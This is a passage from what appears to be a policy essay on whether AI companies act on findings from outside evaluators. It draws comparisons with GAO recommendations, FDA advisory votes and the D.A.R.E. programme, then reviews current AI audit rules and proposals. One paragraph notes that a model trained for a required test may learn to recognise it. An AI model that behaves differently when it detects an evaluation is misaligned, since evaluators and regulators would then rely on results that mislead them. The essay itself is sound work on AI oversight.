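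The 77 per cent figure is hard to compare with the 14 per cent of significant AI findings that drew a public response. GAO recommends a specific action to a specific agency, whereas an AI finding may only describe a danger. GAO also waits five years before calculating its figure.

A high rate may also reflect easy recommendations. GAO's staff choose what to recommend, and a target of 80 per cent gives them some reason to prefer changes that agencies will accept. In one success from GAO's report, the federal disaster agency updated a guide for grant recipients with instructions for reporting suspected fraud. That counts as much in the percentage as the Small Business Administration's tighter checks on pandemic loans, which GAO credits with saving $16.6 billion.

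Progress on the most important recommendations can be slower. Legis1, a website that follows GAO's work, reports that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, closed three of its eight priority recommendations in a year, and that NASA made no progress on four of its own. But GAO picks its priorities from recommendations that agencies have not yet carried out, so the list will always include some that are slow to close.

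Of the congressional staff who answered GAO's survey, 98 per cent said its work was on time. Even with prompt reports, yearly checks and a public record, agencies had not carried out nearly a quarter of the recommendations after five years. GAO has no comparison group of untracked recommendations, so its figures can't show how much the tracking helps.

The system's slow pace is also a problem for anyone who wants to copy it for AI. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student borrowers, and the Department of Education set them in October 2024. In that time, an AI company would have replaced the evaluated model several times.

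### When a regulator follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for an advisory vote on whether it should approve a drug. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the agency then did. The second-to-last row of the table is calculated from the study's totals.

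| Subject of the vote | Committee's advice | Times the FDA followed it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new drug | Approve | 142 of 147 | 97% |
| A new drug | Do not approve | 40 of 60 | 67% |
| A new use for an existing drug | Approve | 33 of 36 | 92% |
| A new use for an existing drug | Do not approve | 18 of 21 | 86% |
| Other, including withdrawals and safety measures | Various | 29 of 34 | 85% |
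| All votes | | 262 of 298 | 88% |

The FDA went against 36 committee votes in all, and in 23 of those cases it approved something the committee had advised against. An AI evaluator who reports a danger is in much the same position as a committee that votes no, because both ask the decision-maker to hold back something that a company wants to sell and other people may want to use. The 67 per cent rate at which the FDA followed no votes is therefore a better guide than the overall rate of 88 per cent to how a regulator might respond to an unwelcome finding, even when it has asked for the advice and has the legal power to act on it.

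An earlier study, reported in MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), found instead that the agency was slightly more likely to be stricter than its advisers than more lenient. It was more restrictive in 23 per cent of cases where they had given a favourable recommendation, and less restrictive than they advised in 19 per cent of cases. The two studies may disagree because a more restrictive decision can still be an approval, for instance if the FDA approves a drug for fewer patients than the committee had in mind.

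Approving a drug after a negative vote isn't necessarily a mistake. In 2019 a committee voted 8 to 5 to delay approving Xpovio, a treatment for a blood cancer, but the FDA approved it for patients who had already tried many other treatments. The experts were divided, and patients with few options left may reasonably accept more uncertainty about a drug.

Agreement also doesn't prove influence, because the agency's staff and the committee members look at much the same trial results and would often reach the same view without a vote.

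The FDA also decides when to consult its advisory committees, and it has been consulting them less. The committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 55 per cent of the drugs approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with 6 per cent in 2021. These figures don't show that the agency was avoiding awkward advice. But an organisation that finds it burdensome to answer its advisers can consult them less, and a count of how often it follows their advice won't show this.

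### Imposed use and the D.A.R.E. programme

Some rules require people to act on evidence as well as reply to it. Researchers call this imposed use, which the William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) describes as use under a mandate. The term is closely associated with Carol Weiss's work on Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or D.A.R.E., a programme in which American police officers teach school pupils to resist drugs.

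D.A.R.E. reached millions of children and spread to 43 countries. According to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, more than 30 evaluations have found that it had a negligible long-term effect on teenage drug use. The people who ran it knew about this research. In 1993 the research institute RTI told a conference that D.A.R.E. did not reduce drug use and was less effective than programmes that received much less government money. Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001) recounts that D.A.R.E. attacked the study in public and lobbied the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) to suppress it. The NIJ refused to endorse the report, but said it was following its peer reviewers, not giving in to pressure. The *American Journal of Public Health* published the study the next year.

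Schools kept D.A.R.E., sometimes for good reasons. *Good reasons for ignoring good evaluation* (Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss, 2005) reports that some local officials had never expected a few lessons to stop teenagers taking drugs. They valued the contact between pupils and police officers, which an evaluation of drug use doesn't measure. A school district that wants its pupils to know a police officer can reasonably keep D.A.R.E. for that purpose, but it then has no good reason to pay for the lessons with money meant for preventing drug use.

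In a related study, the same three researchers found that districts which had resisted the evaluations for years began to drop or replace D.A.R.E. when the federal Department of Education tied its drug-prevention grants to evidence of effectiveness. D.A.R.E. was not on the department's list of approved programmes. The programme continued, however, and *Just say no DARE* (Rosenbaum, 2007) still called for governments to end it or cut it back sharply.

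A financial penalty can change a decision without changing anyone's view of the evidence. The executive in the earlier example released a flagged model because a delay would cost her $20 million and she expected to lose only $14.8 million by releasing it. If a government customer would cancel a contract worth more than $5.2 million to her over the release, she would delay instead. An executive who dismissed the test entirely would expect to lose only $2.5 million by releasing the model, so she would delay only if the contract was worth more than $17.5 million. A large enough penalty can therefore overcome both conflicting aims and disbelief, which a duty to give reasons cannot.

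The penalty applies equally when the test is wrong. About 70 per cent of the flags in that example were false alarms, and the executive would lose her contract over those too. Requiring people to use evidence also gives them little reason to think about it. A school district that must pick a programme from an approved list can do so without reading any evaluations, and good programmes that nobody has yet evaluated stay off the list.

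Lists of approved AI tests would probably go out of date much faster than lists of school programmes. Developers can train a model to do well on a test they know the law requires, and the model may learn to recognise the test. A rule requiring a response is easiest to defend for findings like the attack on ChatGPT Agent, which engineers could rerun to check whether their fix worked. Ambiguous results make such a rule much harder to defend, because the right response may be to run a better test.

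### What the AI rules and proposals ask for

Casper and his co-authors at the Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that companies would respond more consistently if formal mechanisms existed for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Existing AI rules mostly cover access and tend to require an audit without specifying what the company must do about the results.

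The White House accord of 29 September 2026 goes somewhat further. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to set up four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with the problems they raise.

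In December the companies added deadlines to their pledges. By the end of the month, each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

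The accord makes someone responsible for problems, which many safety frameworks did not. Under its terms, if the internal team treated the attack as a problem to fix, the executive in the invented case could not forward a report and forget it. But the commitments set no deadline for answering a finding and don't require the answer to be public. They also provide for fixing problems but not for refusing to fix one and explaining why. A company that disagrees with a finding may therefore be tempted to decide that it isn't a problem, which leaves no reason on record. The outside auditor assesses the company's controls, so a warning from a university group or a government institute might never enter the process.

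State laws differ on whether a company must have an audit. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, review the laws on independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. A California law passed in September 2026 allows the state to recognise such bodies but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that this audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements. A company might therefore pass without having answered an outside evaluator's warning, unless the law requires a response.

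Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, licensed bodies would assess large developers every six months to verify that they are reducing catastrophic risks. Frequent assessments allow follow-up, because the assessor can begin each one by asking what the company did about the last report. But six months is much longer than the eight days in the invented case.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage, calls for much deeper audits than any of these laws require. Auditors would see confidential records, interview staff and examine how the company makes safety decisions. Their full reports, including recommendations, would go to the board and executives and in some cases to regulators. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer held. None of the proposal's eight design principles gives a company a deadline for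 answering a recommendation. A duty to respond would be easy to add, though, because auditors who examine safety decisions could also ask how the company handled earlier findings.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Must the company have an audit? | What happens to a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes, with no date for finishing it | The company is to fix problems, with no deadline or public reply |
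| Illinois law | In force for audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Kalkar and colleagues describe no duty to answer |
| California law | Passed | No | Kalkar and colleagues describe no duty to answer |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill | Yes, every six months | Assessors verify that the company is reducing risks |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal | Yes | Recommendations go to the board and executives |
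| Belfer Center study | Proposal | It calls for formal access for evaluators | It calls for response, repair, verification and follow-up |

Any of these rules would also need to deal with updates. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting that the evaluator examined, and that a changed system needs a new review. This is sensible, but it would let a company answer almost any finding by truthfully saying that the evaluator tested an older version. A rule could require the company to state whether the new version fixes the problem and how it knows.

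### Box-ticking, softer findings and lost access

A company can satisfy a requirement to respond without saying anything of substance. It could answer every evaluator's report with, "We have reviewed this finding and consider the remaining risk acceptable," and official statistics would show that every finding had received a response. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the concern that audits themselves could become this kind of checkbox exercise.

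Whoever checks the answers can guard against boilerplate by asking for reasons that can be tested. If the head of security writes that account monitoring will catch people who use the trick, the evaluator can open a few accounts, use the trick and see whether the monitoring catches them. Requiring fewer answers also helps. Companies could properly answer each of the significant-risk findings in the Belfer Center study, which averaged about four a month across all developers. If they had to answer all 1,120 findings, staff would soon be pasting in standard paragraphs.

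If companies must respond only to serious findings, they gain a good deal when an evaluator calls a finding moderate. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outsiders often can't tell whether someone has softened or withheld a bad result. It would let companies correct factual errors in a draft, which is fair because evaluators do make mistakes, but a company can also use that stage to press for gentler wording. An evaluator could keep the first draft and a record of every change, so that a supervisor can later check whether any changes were favours to the company rather than corrections.

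*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The paper also recommends standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. These measures would do less to stop an evaluator from softening her findings out of ambition. If funders judge evaluators by how many of their findings companies accept, evaluators will learn to report what companies will accept, much as GAO's target may encourage it to make easy recommendations.

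Evaluators may also lose their access, which companies still mostly grant voluntarily. Kalkar and colleagues think disputes over publishing results already threaten the independence of the newest arrangements. Aswad questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, 2026). A company that must respond to whatever its evaluators find has a reason to invite fewer of them or steer them towards safer subjects. If the duty to respond applies only to companies that invite evaluators, the most secretive companies will have the fewest findings to respond to.

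A duty to respond therefore works best alongside a duty to be evaluated, such as the annual audit that Illinois will require. Without a duty to be evaluated, a regulator could at least require companies to respond to findings about released models from any evaluator who meets a published standard, since a company can't easily keep outsiders from testing a product it sells to the public. That rule would not cover unreleased models, where a response could still change the launch.
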